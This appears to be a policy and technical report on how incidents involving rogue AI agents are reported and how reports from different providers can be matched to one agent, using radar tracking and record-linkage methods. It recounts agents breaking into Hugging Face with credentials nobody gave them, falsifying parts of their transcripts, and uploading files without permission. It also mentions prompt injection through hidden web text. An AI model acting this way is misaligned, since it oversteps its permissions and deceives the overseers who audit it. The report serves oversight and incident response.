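The table compares these laws with three American channels that are voluntary for most companies. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, runs an online form for victims of cyber attacks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA (the American electronic intelligence agency) and CISA, contains advice for organisations that train or test agents. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposal from an industry alliance.

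| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after the provider becomes aware, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Authority in the country where it happened | First report may be incomplete | Binding once the Act's high-risk rules apply |
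| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The incident and possible corrective measures | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
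| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| CISA's form | A cyber incident | None for most organisations | CISA | Kind of attack and techniques observed | Voluntary, except for federal civilian agencies |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | A control incident or near miss | After any reports that other laws require | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA | What the agent did without permission, and why | Voluntary |
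| SAFE draft | Unauthorised access, breach of confidential data, continued probing, some near misses | 4 business days, 30 days and 90 days | Affected parties, SAFE, then the public | Confidential report, public factual report, update on repairs | Proposal |

Under the European rules, whether an incident must be reported depends on the harm it causes. A deployer of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid, has to tell both the provider and the authority when it notices a serious incident. The travel agency's rebooking agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so this rule wouldn't apply to it.

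Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets specific deadlines. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code also lists what to report, including the start and end dates, the model, the chain of events and any related near misses.

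California's law covers four kinds of event: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer. Deception counts only if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

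The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it could have qualified as a reportable incident only on the grounds of deception. The agents falsified small parts of their transcripts, but lawyers could dispute whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law has a shorter deadline but a similar trigger, so it would not have settled that dispute.

Other companies may learn little even from an incident that must be reported. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. If a developer's agent breaks into an organisation's systems, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn that organisation. Victims therefore couldn't compare reports from two developers, although an official who received both could.

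### Reports from victims

Victims of a break-in have their own channel, CISA's incident form. According to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026), the agency revised the form in November so that analysts can recognise attacks on different organisations as one campaign. Victims now say whether an incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider. They describe what they saw using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information, and a victim can file one without creating an account.

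Of the government channels, this channel is the closest to what a shared picture would need, because its purpose is to compare reports from organisations that don't know about each other. But shared terms can only narrow the search for related reports. Two victims might both report that an intruder used stolen logins, which describes many attacks by both people and programs.

Most victims can also choose not to report. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, requires CISA to make critical infrastructure companies report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rule that would put this into effect was still awaiting White House review in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

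### Promises from developers

OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing incidents on 16 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes how researchers report unintended behaviour to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The company wants to inform the public even before it finishes an investigation. Along with the rules, it released details of six incidents, including one from October 2025 in which a model uploaded a file to a public hosting service so it could cite the file in its answer. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no common standard and said it hoped to develop more objective criteria with others.

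Governments want to hear about incidents sooner. On 13 October the Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details immediately. Two days later OpenAI's Chris Lehane promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore once the company was confident that an incident had occurred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that he didn't commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether the government would set one.

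A promise to report "once confident" lets the company decide when it has to report. Lehane accepted that OpenAI should have reported the Medicare break-in much faster. He also pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know at once. An early notice that states how certain each fact is, followed by corrections, would partly satisfy both.

### What counts as a control incident

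On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued incident response practices that define incidents caused by AI agents separately. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices use the term "super intelligence" because an executive order required federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The practices therefore apply to existing AI agents.

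In a control incident, one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the controls that keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A near miss creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but doesn't become one.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server causes both. An agent that contacts outsiders without permission, or makes an unauthorised payment with a company card it was allowed to use, causes only a control incident.

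The agencies classify some events differently even though they look identical from outside. If an agent sends scam emails because it misread its task, that is a control incident. If it sends the same emails because hidden text on a web page tricked it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would not count either, because people directed the agents.

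The distinction helps a developer find out what went wrong, since a disobedient agent and a deceived one need different repairs. A victim usually can't apply it. Hugging Face's staff knew in July that an agent had broken in, but they had no access to its instructions. If a reporting system accepted only control incidents, its operators would have had to reject the staff's report or guess whether it qualified. A shared record would be more useful if it included reports of any unexplained agent activity, with the cause added later.

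According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, after an incident, operators should also notify everyone whose systems the agent exploited, including those who weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security teams. After making any reports the law requires, they should voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA.

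To support these reports, operators should keep time-stamped logs that agents can't alter, along with the model's weights, its reasoning and any actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the main facts, and models from a different family should check them too. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, some of the agents that read the evidence ran on one of the models under suspicion.

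In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance "leaves victims dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly fair, because the agencies wrote for organisations that run agents, and a victim can do little with advice to preserve model weights. But the agencies do tell operators to notify affected parties and to set up a channel for reports from outsiders. The moderators of DSEwiki could have used such a channel in June.

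It is unclear how many companies will follow voluntary practices. A National Law Review article by lawyers predicts that courts and insurers will treat these practices as a benchmark for reasonable behaviour, which would give companies a reason to comply. It also advises companies to consider running investigations through their legal counsel so that they can keep the findings out of court. That could make them slower to share those findings with others.

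### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

SAFE would cover more kinds of companies than the laws do. Companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, drafted it, and The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for public comment on 4 August. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that the draft invites AI developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

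Members would report three kinds of event:

- An AI system gets into someone else's system, or exploits it, without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It continues to probe a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to.

They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, incidents must be reported whatever their cause, even if an agent's belief that it was in a simulation explains what happened. This would cover the agents that attacked real organisations during badly configured tests, and it avoids the problem that victims have with the official definition of a control incident.

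A member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate, and an update on its repairs within 90.

If these rules had applied to OpenAI in the Medicare case, the confidential report would have been due on 18 August, the public one on 11 September and the update on 10 November. These deadlines count from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the break-in. Australia should have heard well before 10 September, when OpenAI's email arrived. The rules would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in, because a deadline can't start until somebody knows about the incident.

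Members would also preserve evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool requests, identities, permissions and credentials. SAFE would analyse incidents for recurring failures and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation says SAFE might also publish reusable tests and detection rules, and that no single company or part of the industry would control its findings.

One argument for a new channel is that existing systems for reporting software flaws are designed for flaws that can be fixed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that when a model uses access it should never have had, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability to catalog. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross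 a boundary.

The draft's main weakness is that it has no legal safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from penalties or lawsuits over what it discloses. If a member reported a break-in within four days, its report could be used against it in court, even though it was written before the member knew the full story. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But Nvidia founded the alliance, and companies' support for a draft is weak evidence of how they would act after an embarrassing incident.

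SAFE still appears to be a draft. News since August has mostly been about the alliance itself, which the Linux Foundation now runs. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that the alliance's website listed more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said hundreds more were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members.

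The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic matters more than the length of the queue, because their agents caused the best-documented incidents of the year and the draft would require only members to report. As a member, Hugging Face could have reported its break-in, but the records showing how many agents took part belonged to OpenAI.

### How aviation reporting differs

SAFE's backers say they modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected reports since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily describe safety problems, such as flying at the wrong altitude or misunderstanding an instruction. NASA's analysts read the reports, sometimes call the authors for details, then remove identifying information. They send warnings about urgent hazards and publish the anonymised accounts in a searchable database.

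The American regulator, the FAA, pays for the system but doesn't run it. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This protection gives pilots a strong personal reason to report, though it doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. SAFE has copied the system's confidentiality and independent analysis but not this protection.

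The NASA system does not cover flight accidents, although the Linux Foundation describes it as a way to analyse and respond to them. In the United States, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and examines flight recorders. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that an agent's harness is like a flight recorder. The draft combines the two bodies' jobs, which have different requirements. People report their mistakes more readily if nobody can trace the report to them, but accident investigators need to know exactly whose aircraft was involved.

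Sharing reports about agents creates the same conflict. NASA generalises or removes dates, times and other details that might reveal a reporter's identity, but an organisation would need those details to match another's agent report with its own logs. SAFE could keep two versions of each report, a full one that only its analysts can search and an anonymised one for everybody else. The analysts could then put two organisations in touch without publishing either's name.

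Senator Edward Markey has proposed a federal body closer to the accident investigators. ExecutiveGov reports that his Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, would create a five-member board to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging risks from AI. It would not be a regulator. It could examine a few large cases in depth but would be poorly suited to collecting thousands of small sightings.

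### Public databases and FLARE-AI

Two public databases collect AI incidents worldwide. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions that normally link to published articles. Its editors group articles about the same event under one incident number, doing by hand the matching that a shared picture would require. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers cases from international news. The OECD counts an event as an incident if it caused harm and as a hazard if it plausibly could have.

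Both are useful for studying what has gone wrong, but they can contain little that journalists and companies don't already know. The OECD acknowledges that public reports capture only part of what happens, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The Medicare break-in took place in June, but no news database could have listed it before September. Near misses inside a company may never reach the news. A rise in entries might also reflect growing press interest, so the databases can't show how often agents go wrong.

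FLARE-AI is a single form that people can use to report flaws they find in AI models. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain that someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company, which can take a day or more. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that these covered different problems, categorised harms in incompatible ways and had different rules on anonymity. They then built FLARE-AI with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations.

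Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a reporting tool, as a demonstration in July 2026. A reporter answers six to 30 questions, and the form shows only those that apply. The software suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should receive the report. The reporter chooses among them and downloads a machine-readable copy. At release, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through FLARE-AI.

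One form for many recipients would remove much of the repeated work, and if they all kept the same report number, they would at least know they were discussing the same report. But the suggestions depend on what the reporter already knows, and the hotel owner who received the agent's email couldn't name the model or the company behind it. FLARE-AI is also better suited to flaws that affect every copy of a model than to the actions of one instance.

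Mittelsteadt and colleagues' Agentic Security Alert Standard would serve a different purpose, giving defenders a common format for alerts about agents that attack computers. If an agent attacked one organisation's decoy, the alert could help another organisation recognise the same kind of attack. These alerts could travel much faster than written incident reports. Like SAFE, the standard is only a proposal.

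### The details that make a report matchable

Suppose a bank sees an agent trying stolen passwords between 14:02 and 14:09, and a cloud company has a customer whose machine sent unusual traffic that afternoon. To find out whether these are the same event, the two companies need details that both might have recorded. Six are especially useful:

- The time, including the time zone and how accurate the clock is.
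- The instance identifier, if the agent presented one.
- The model and version, and whether somebody inferred them or read them from a log.
- The account or credentials that the agent used.
- The target, such as a web address or server name.
- The agent's lineage, as far as anyone recorded it.

The next table shows which of these details the stated contents of four channels include. For SAFE and the American practices, it lists evidence that operators should keep but might hand over only on request.

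| Detail | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | SAFE draft | NIST, NSA and CISA practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Date only | Start and end dates | In the record of the agent's steps | Time-stamped logs |
| Instance identifier | No | No | "Identities", without a set format | Not as a separate item |
| Model | No | Yes | Not as a separate item | Saved weights |
| Credentials used | No | No | Yes | Not as a separate item; operators should revoke them |
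| Target | No | Victim or affected group | In the requests for tools | In the requests for tools and network logs |
| Lineage | No | No | No | No, but investigators should check similar agents |

The contents California requires would be enough to tell an official that something happened. They would rarely be enough for a match, because a date covers 24 hours and a busy website may receive millions of requests in that time. A developer could put more in the short description, but free text is hard to compare automatically. SAFE's list is the best of the four, but it lacks lineage, so if a sub-agent broke into a bank, the evidence might identify the sub-agent without showing which instance had started it.

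Eurasia Review's opinion article instead calls for a short international record of near misses, containing the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond them, the evidence, how someone detected and stopped it, any effects on others, and the conditions for restarting. The record would also separate observed behaviour from theories about what the agent intended. Such records would help investigators compare causes, but two organisations could each complete one in full without discovering that they had seen the same agent.

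More detailed American guidance is coming. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. According to ExecutiveGov, participants wanted common formats for incident reports, better ways to trace an agent's work through several systems, and detailed records of agents, models, identities and suppliers. They also wanted contracts that require suppliers to report incidents and provide evidence, since a model company or cloud host may hold records that its customer needs.

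NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible split into one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST will also consider changes to its guides on logging and sharing threat information. These guides would be natural places to require an instance identifier and lineage, but the plans don't yet specify a format.

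### Carrying the details in STIX

A suitable format may be able to build on STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which security teams already use to exchange information about attacks. The standards body OASIS maintains it. A STIX report is a set of machine-readable entries. Some describe things, such as an account, a web address or a piece of software, and others describe the relationships between them.

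Here is how the bank could report its suspicious visitor, assuming that it had managed to learn all six details:

| Detail | Invented example | Possible place in STIX |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02 to 14:09 | First and last times in an "observed data" entry |
| Instance identifier | Instance 17, with the code for its signing key | An "identity" entry for a system |
| Model | Name and version | A "software" entry |
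| Credentials used | The login name | A "user account" entry |
| Target | The address of the bank's login page | A "URL" entry |
| Lineage | Started by instance 3 | A relationship between two "identity" entries |

An observed-data entry only records that something happened, so the bank wouldn't have to claim that the agent was malicious. If the bank had inferred the model from the visitor's behaviour, it could put that inference in a separate entry with a confidence score from 0 to 100. STIX entries can also carry labels that limit who may see them.

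STIX would help with matching accounts and web addresses, because software can calculate their reference numbers from their contents. Two companies that describe the same address in the same way get the same number without consulting each other. But the numbers for identities are random, so if the bank and the cloud company each created an entry for instance 17, the entries would have different numbers, and someone would have to compare the identifiers inside them.

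Lineage would need the most work. STIX can record which program on a machine started another, but this wouldn't naturally cover an instance that moved to a new cloud or resumed from a saved history. Users can invent their own relationship names, such as "started by" or "copied from", but they would have to agree on what these mean, or one company could record an agent as a copy while another records it as a sub-agent. The standard's own incident entry is also little more than a title and description, so details such as the agent's permissions would need an extension.

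The companies would also have to handle credentials carefully. STIX has a field for an account's plain-text password, and a company that filled it in could give every recipient a working login. For the long random keys that programs use, a company could instead share a hash, which is a code calculated from the key that can't practically be reversed. Another company with the same key in its logs would calculate the same hash. Hashing is less safe for ordinary passwords, because a recipient could hash millions of common ones and look for a match.

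## How can one tell that two reports concern the same agent?

If a bank reports a suspicious visitor and a cloud company reports unusual traffic that same afternoon, somebody has to decide whether one agent was behind both, even if the reports use the same format. Engineers who track aircraft call this problem data association, and statisticians who match census or medical files call it record linkage. Data association relies on the order and timing of reports, while record linkage compares whatever details both reports include. Tracking agents across providers would probably require both methods.

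### How a radar tracker matches reports

A radar scans the sky at regular intervals and produces a batch of position reports each time. *Data Association Algorithms for Multiple Target Tracking* (McMillan and Lim, 1990), a Canadian defence research report, describes how a tracker handles each batch. From an aircraft's last estimated position and speed, the tracker predicts where the aircraft should be now. It draws a region called a gate around the prediction and rules out any report outside it. Then it assigns the remaining reports to tracks and uses them to correct each track's position and speed.

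In one dimension, a report passes the gate if:

(y − ŷ)² / s² ≤ g²

Here y is the reported position and ŷ the predicted one. The standard deviation s measures how far apart the two typically are when the report comes from that aircraft, and g is the number of standard deviations the tracker allows. If the predicted position is 100 km, s is 1 km and g is 3, the tracker rules out any report below 97 km or above 103 km. Real trackers apply the same test in several dimensions at once.

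Gating is quick and usually removes most candidates. It doesn't help much when aircraft are close together compared with the errors in their predicted positions, as when fighters fly in tight formation. Their gates overlap, and one report may fit several tracks.

### Three ways to assign the remaining reports

The simplest method is nearest-neighbour assignment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a version that measures the distance between every track and every report, then picks the pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose report 1 is 1 km from track A's predicted position and 1.5 km from track B's, while report 2 is 2 km from A's and 5 km from B's. Matching A with report 1, its closest, would leave B with report 2, for a total of 6 km. The tracker instead matches A with report 2 and B with report 1, for a total of 3.5 km. A report that fits no track may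 start a new one.

This method is fast, but it commits to one assignment at every scan. McMillan and Lim warn that a wrong assignment leads to a poor prediction, which makes the next assignment more likely to be wrong.

Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) uses all the reports in the gate instead of choosing one. The tracker estimates the probability that each report belongs to a track, then moves the track towards the average of the reports, weighted by those probabilities. If a report at 101 km has a probability of 70 per cent and one at 99 km has 30 per cent, the weighted average is 100.4 km. The method is "joint" because the tracker calculates the probabilities for all tracks together. *PKF* (2024), a paper on tracking multiple objects, points out that several tracks can end up following the same object if the tracker handles each track separately.

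*Probabilistic Data Association Avoiding Track Coalescence* (Blom and Bloem, 2000) reports that even the joint method tends to pull neighbouring tracks together. Keeping only the most likely assignment at each step can prevent this, but the tracker then handles false reports and missed detections poorly. In the paper's simulations, new versions of the method that combined averaging with some pruning avoided both problems.

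Averaging makes less sense for agents, because there is no halfway point between an airline's booking system and a bank's login page. A monitor could record a 70 per cent chance that an agent is at the airline and a 30 per cent chance that it is at the bank. But if the monitor also added the accounts from both reports to the agent's track, the wrong account would stay there and cause the monitor to add more wrong reports.

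Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) keeps several complete explanations of the reports and uses later evidence to choose between them. Reid published the method in 1979 and discusses that period in an interview, *The Birth of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Chee and Reid, 2024).

The number of possible explanations grows quickly with each scan. In an example from McMillan and Lim, a tracker follows two aircraft and receives three reports. One report lies in both aircraft's gates, and the other two lie only in the second aircraft's gate. Each report could also come from a new aircraft or be a false alarm, and no aircraft can account for more than one report. The three reports therefore have 28 possible explanations. If each of the next two scans multiplied that number by 28, there would be almost 22,000.

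Trackers therefore drop explanations that fall below a set probability, keep only a fixed number of the best, or combine those that agree about the most recent scans. They also divide the aircraft into groups that share no reports and solve each group separately. *Fundamentals and Advances in Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking*, a NATO lecture by Coraluppi, describes settling on a single explanation after a limited delay. Someone who can't wait can use the most likely explanation so far, though it may change.

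Of the three methods, MHT seems to suit agents best, because early evidence is often ambiguous and the decisive clue may arrive days later. In the Hugging Face case, investigators confirmed the match a week after the break-in ended. A system that had already settled on a different explanation would have had to reverse that decision.

### Tracking without position or speed

Software has no speed from which to predict its next position, so *Process Query Systems* (Cybenko and Berk, 2007) instead uses a list of states and the allowed moves between them. A computer attack, for instance, might go from reconnaissance to intrusion to data theft. Nobody can observe the state directly, but each state tends to leave certain log entries.

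In one example, two processes can both produce an event called x. After four events, including two x's, there are four possible explanations. The fifth event can come only from a process still in its opening state. That process can't have produced either x, so the other must have produced both, and only one explanation remains.

The travel agency's agents could be tracked in a similar way if each instance had to find a seat before booking it and book it before paying. If the airline logs a search and a payment company logs a payment one second later, with no booking in between, the two entries probably come from different instances. This inference would fail if an instance could skip a step or if one of the companies missed an entry.

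Cybenko and Berk tested their system on a network of more than 1,000 computers, using logs from dozens of services. The system had models of worms, slow scans and break-ins that moved from one machine to another. In government-run tests, it reduced the amount of data by a factor of more than 200. This reduction helps administrators, but it doesn't measure how often the system grouped events correctly. Cybenko and Berk also acknowledge that the matching problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

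*Temporal and Spatial Distributed Event Correlation for Network Security*, by Jiang and Cybenko, uses estimation methods to connect evidence of an attack from different parts of a network. *On the application of multiple hypothesis tracking to the cyber domain*, by Schwoegler, Holsopple and colleagues (2011), proposes extending that method to cyber attacks because existing tools could not undo an association once they had made it.

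These are the closest precedents, but they track attacks on computer networks, not AI agents that move between providers. The fingerprinting studies involve AI agents, but Kang and colleagues match sessions to agent systems, and Lugoloobi and colleagues match them to models. None of these works tests whether tracking methods can show that two reports from different providers concern the same instance.

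Gating would certainly be weaker, because distance rules out almost nothing when an agent and its copies can appear anywhere at once. A monitor would have to use other limits:

- An instance can't act before it starts or after it stops. The monitor would need the harness's logs to know these times, and would have to allow for inaccurate clocks.
- Some steps have to happen in a certain order, as in the booking example.
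- An instance normally can't use an account without the right credentials.

Ruling out a match because the agent lacked the relevant permission would be risky. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with credentials that nobody had given them, so a monitor that considered only authorised accounts would have ruled out the correct match. It would be safer to treat a missing permission only as evidence against a match.

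Trackers also usually assume that each target produces at most one report per scan, but a single action by an agent can produce entries at the model company, the cloud company and the airline. Coraluppi extends MHT to several reports per target, but the number of possible groupings soon becomes unmanageable. Ten reports can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways. He suggests grouping related reports before assigning the groups to tracks. For agents, trackers could do much of the grouping within one company by session number.

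### How matching details change the odds

When gating leaves thousands of candidates, the details in the reports have to do most of the work. In 1969, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, set out a rule for using them. It relies on two probabilities for each detail:

- m is the probability that the detail agrees when two records concern the same person or thing.
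- u is the probability that it agrees when they concern different ones.

A detail is useful for matching when m, the probability that it agrees in two records of the same person, is much larger than u, the probability that it agrees in records of two different people. Two records of the same person will usually give the same sex, but so will about half of all pairs of records for different people. Agreement on a rare surname is much stronger evidence because different people seldom share one.

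The effect on the odds follows from Bayes' theorem. Let P be the probability of a match before anyone compares the detail, and let D be the overall probability that the detail agrees. If it does agree, the probability of a match becomes P × m / D, and the probability of a non-match becomes (1 − P) × u / D. Dividing one by the other removes D:

new odds of a match = old odds × m / u

If the detail disagrees, the multiplier is (1 − m) / (1 − u), which is below 1 for any useful detail. A missing detail normally leaves the odds unchanged. When the details are independent, their multipliers can be multiplied together. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 mean a probability of 75 per cent.

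Fellegi and Sunter's own rule ranks every pair of records by its combined m/u and doesn't require the prior odds of a match. Pairs above an upper threshold count as links, pairs below a lower one count as non-links, and a person checks those in between. The thresholds depend on how many false links and missed matches the user will tolerate. Fellegi and Sunter prove that no other rule with the same error limits leaves fewer pairs to check. According to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*, their version is stated in terms of error rates, and Bayes' theorem gives a related way to interpret the result.

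### An invented example

Suppose the cloud company had 10,000 instances running that afternoon, and the bank's visitor was one of them. Before anyone compares the details, the odds that any particular instance is the visitor are about 1 in 10,000. The bank and the cloud company then find one instance that agrees with the bank's report on three details:

- **Model family.** m is 0.9 and u is 0.3, so agreement multiplies the odds by 3.
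- **Target and time.** m is 0.8 and u is 0.05, so agreement multiplies them by 16.
- **Tool pattern,** meaning which tools the agent used and in what order. m is 0.7 and u is 0.01, so agreement multiplies them by 70.

Together, the three details multiply the odds by 3,360, to about 0.34, which is a probability of about 25 per cent. The table compares this result with three other cases. All the numbers are invented.

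| What agrees | Odds multiplied by | Match probability | Wrong instances expected to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family, target and time, tool pattern | 3,360 | 25% | 1.5 |
| The same three, when copies share the tool pattern (u = 0.5) | 67 | 0.7% | 75 |
| A signed instance identifier alone (m = 0.95, u = 0.000001) | 950,000 | 99% | 0.01 |
| The identifier alone, when instances share credentials (u = 0.001) | 950 | 9% | 10 |

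The last column shows why three matching details can still leave a lot of doubt. If the details match by chance 15 times in 100,000, one or two wrong instances out of 10,000 will fit the bank's description. That number rises to about 75 if half of the instances are likely to show the same tool pattern because they are copies.

The identifier is much stronger evidence, but only if different instances rarely share one. If the probability that two different instances share an identifier (u) is 0.001, about ten other instances would have the same identifier as the visitor.

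The other three details may not make up for an identifier that ten instances share. If the instances share it because they are copies, they also have the same model and tool pattern, and they might all be working on the same bank's website. In that case the other details add nothing, and the probability stays at 9 per cent. Multiplying all four details, with the tool pattern's u at 0.5, would wrongly give 86 per cent.

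Fellegi and Sunter warn that the results can no longer be read as probabilities when details depend on one another. They believe the method still links records well if the files contain enough identifying information. Copies of an agent are hard to tell apart because their records may lack that information.

### Estimating the numbers and limiting the comparisons

Real systems need measured values for m and u. Fellegi and Sunter suggest calculating them from known frequencies and error rates, or estimating them from the two files. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes how Jaro used expectation-maximization (EM) in 1989 to match a test census of Tampa, Florida, to a later survey. EM alternates between estimating which pairs match and updating m and u from those estimates, so nobody has to identify the true matches first.

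A deployer could measure m and u more directly from its own logs, because it knows which sessions belong to which instance, but the values might soon be out of date. If thousands of companies adopted the same agent product in a week, the u for its tool pattern could rise from 0.01 to 0.5. Fellegi and Sunter allow reusing old values only when the populations are comparable and the process that produces the records hasn't changed.

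The number of comparisons is another obstacle. Two files of 100,000 records each make 10 billion possible pairs. Fellegi and Sunter reduce the work by "blocking", which means comparing only records that share a feature, such as a similar-sounding surname. Blocking misses any true match whose records fall into different blocks. For agents, blocking by hour and target would be fairly safe if the clocks were accurate and both companies recorded the target. Blocking by model would miss an instance that switched to a rival's model between the two reports.

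Judging each pair separately can also produce contradictory matches. The bank's visitor might match both instance 17 and instance 18, although it can't be both. Sadinle (2016), in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, matches all the records in two files together and can leave uncertain matches unresolved. His method outperformed the traditional approach in a range of difficult test cases, and he also used it to merge two lists of casualties from El Salvador's civil war. The method would suit lists that contain each agent only once. If a company gives an instance a new entry after every restart, someone would need to merge those entries first.

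### Reconstructing a family tree

Measuring m for agents first requires deciding what counts as the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) asks whether two processes that receive the same memory are both the original. It proposes rules for what must stay the same, what may change and who may authorise a successor. Under such rules, instance 17 could still count as the same agent after switching models, but a thief's copy presumably wouldn't, even if it behaved identically.

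For monitoring, it is more useful to record how instances are related. Suppose instance 17 is using an airline's booking system at 14:00. At 14:06, a hotel and a bank each report an agent with instance 17's model, tool pattern and booking reference. An ordinary tracker would assign one report to instance 17 and treat the other as a new, unrelated agent. But one agent could be instance 17 and the other its copy, or both could be copies of instance 17, which has since stopped. The tracker therefore has to infer which instances were copied from which, as well as match reports to instances.

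Biologists have a similar problem with dividing cells. *Tracking Cells and their Lineages via Labeled Random Finite Sets* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that follows cells in time-lapse video and labels each one with its identity and ancestry. Its model of cell division also accounts for how a cell's appearance changes before it divides. The paper demonstrates the method on simulations, artificial video and a real recording.

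Agents would be harder to follow than cells. A new cell appears next to its parent, but a copy of an agent can start at another cloud company without any visible change in the original. The copy can also start from a history saved a week earlier. If ten instances appear one after another and each could be a copy of any earlier one, there are 362,880 possible family trees. If instances can also merge, an instance may have two parents, which a tree can't represent.

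Comparing what the instances know can rule out many of these trees. If both agents mention a booking reference that only instance 17 received, at 14:03, they probably share that instance's history up to that point. If only one of them mentions a message from 14:05, their histories may have separated before then, though the other agent might not have used the message. This would require examining the agents' contexts, which may contain customers' private information.

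A watermark deliberately added to an agent's behaviour could also help show whether two reports concern the same agent. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao et al., 2026) proposes AgentAnchor, which uses a secret key for each session to shift the agent's choices of action slightly. A trusted checker can look for the resulting pattern in a disputed log without running the agent again. The checker compares the result with those from wrong keys and gives no answer when the evidence is too weak.

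AgentAnchor is meant to identify an agent's owner. Its session keys could also help tell copies of an agent apart if each copy had its own key. A copy that kept the original's key would have the same watermark, and an owner with something to hide wouldn't add a watermark.

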